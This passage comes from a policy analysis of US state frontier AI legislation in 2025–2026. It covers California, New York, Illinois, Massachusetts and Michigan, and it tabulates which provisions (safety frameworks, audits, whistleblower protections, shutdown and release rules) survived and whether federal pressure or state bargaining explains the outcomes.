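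Federal opposition may even have encouraged Newsom. He said California had to do "a lot more in the absence of federal leadership" and did not rule out calling a special session on AI, according to ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). He was also a possible presidential candidate, and a dispute with Trump about AI could help him politically.

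### Frontier bills that failed or are still pending

Frontier AI bills fared differently from AI bills in general. Six states had frontier bills in early 2026. Three of those states, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah, are Republican, and all three of their bills failed.

These three failures, which followed White House objections in at least Utah and Tennessee, are the best evidence that federal pressure mattered. Eight Republican states passed chatbot laws in the same months, so Republican legislators were willing to regulate AI, but they didn't pass the kind of regulation the White House most disliked. But companies disliked it too, and no state under full Republican control had passed a frontier law before the order either.

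Massachusetts could still pass the strictest state law on frontier models. On 24 July, its Senate approved a rule that would require independent evaluators to test the most capable models for catastrophic risk (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). Evaluators would run these tests every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. Unlike Illinois's auditors, they would assess how dangerous the model itself is.

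The Senate put the rule into an economic development bill, which makes it harder to defeat on its own but ties it to disputes about other subjects. The House had passed its version 148 to 2 without any frontier provisions, and six negotiators have been trying to reconcile the two versions since 30 July. Formal sessions used to end on 31 July in election years, but new rules allow later votes on bills from conference committees, as Healy (2026) reported in *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore*. The proposal therefore has until 5 January 2027. In early December, a House negotiator said that lawmakers might not finish all 12 bills then in conference.

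Anthropic disagrees with OpenAI and Google about the Massachusetts proposal, although Anthropic and OpenAI both supported Illinois's audit. *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) describes the plan as an attempt to set the strictest state safeguards in the country. If the proposal fails, the House's reluctance and the crowded calendar will be enough to explain why.

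**Michigan**'s HB 4668 would require an annual outside audit. It would also cover some cheaper models because it uses spending thresholds instead of 10^26 operations. In mid-2026 CSIS judged that the bill was not close to final approval and that the audit requirement might not survive. The bill had not passed by early December and will lapse with the current legislature at the end of the year.

In July, Brennen listed New Jersey as one of three states considering significant frontier or chatbot proposals, along with California and Massachusetts. New Jersey has not passed a frontier law.

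### The fate of each provision

The table covers the main provisions legislators have proposed for frontier models, along with rules on discrimination and child safety. "State bargaining" includes vetoes and lobbying within a state.

| Provision | What happened | Key dates | Likeliest cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | Enacted in California, New York and Illinois; bills containing them failed in Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah | Enacted September 2025 to July 2026; failed in 2026 | State bargaining for the content, both for the failures |
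| Incident reports | Enacted in the same three states, but California narrowed its list | Narrowed September 2025 | State bargaining |
| Outside audits | Removed in New York and California, enacted in Illinois | Removed by June 2025 and in September 2025; enacted July 2026 | State bargaining |
| Whistleblower protection | Removed in New York, narrowed in California, enacted in Illinois and Connecticut | Removed by June 2025; narrowed September 2025; enacted 2026 | State bargaining |
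| Developer liability for catastrophic harm | In SB 1047, but in none of the three laws | Vetoed September 2024 | State bargaining |
| Release bans | Vetoed in California, replaced in New York, left out in Illinois | September 2024; December 2025 to March 2026; May 2026 | State bargaining, with some federal influence possible in New York |
| Discrimination rules | Colorado replaced its law; California's broad bill stalled | Delays in summer and September 2025; Colorado's rewrite May 2026 | Both, but mainly state bargaining |
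| Child-safety rules | Spread to many states and became stricter in California | 2025 and 2026 | State politics, perhaps helped by the federal exception |

State AI safety bills lost their strongest provisions before Trump began his second term and eight months before House Republicans proposed the moratorium. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 in September 2024 ended California's release ban, its developer liability, and its requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely. CSIS found no such shutdown requirement in any of the later bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York.

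The next cuts, in New York and California, came between May and September 2025, when the moratorium was pending or recently defeated. The moratorium gave legislators little reason to make these cuts, because it would have suspended mild frontier laws as well as strict ones. A legislator worried about the moratorium would have done better to abandon the bill or wait.

Mandatory shutdown powers and outside evaluations also ran into trouble in the European Union, where no higher government was threatening to override the law. EU legislators never seriously considered a mandatory shutdown power, according to CSIS, and the text of the AI Act does not require outside evaluations of the most capable models. A voluntary code that accompanies the act does call for them, with exceptions, and industry fought that too.

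After December 2025, frontier AI legislation in Democratic states more often became stronger than weaker, which suggests that federal pressure did not decide which provisions survived there. Illinois enacted the first audit requirement, and the Massachusetts Senate voted for a stricter one.

New York best fits the theory that federal pressure changed what states pass. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, eight days after Trump's order, on condition that legislators remove the release ban. The order may have strengthened her position in the last days of the talks. But she kept the disclosure duties, although Trump had specifically targeted compelled disclosure. Her own objections and OpenAI's lobbying for California's text explain her choice better than the order does.

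The two causes are harder to separate in discrimination law, because federal officials sued over Colorado's act while legislators were already preparing to replace it. States gave up release bans, but the senators whose negotiations Stan described were considering a similar federal power. Brennen notes that the administration has restricted or delayed the release of advanced models on national-security grounds.

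The prospect of a federal law did influence the wording of one part of the frontier laws, the clauses that let a developer meet a federal standard instead of a state one. When Newsom signed SB 53, he wrote that the state would need to align its rules with any national standards that "maintain or exceed the protections in this bill", according to Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025). Illinois's legislators used the same idea to bargain, making their acceptance of federal rules depend on audits.
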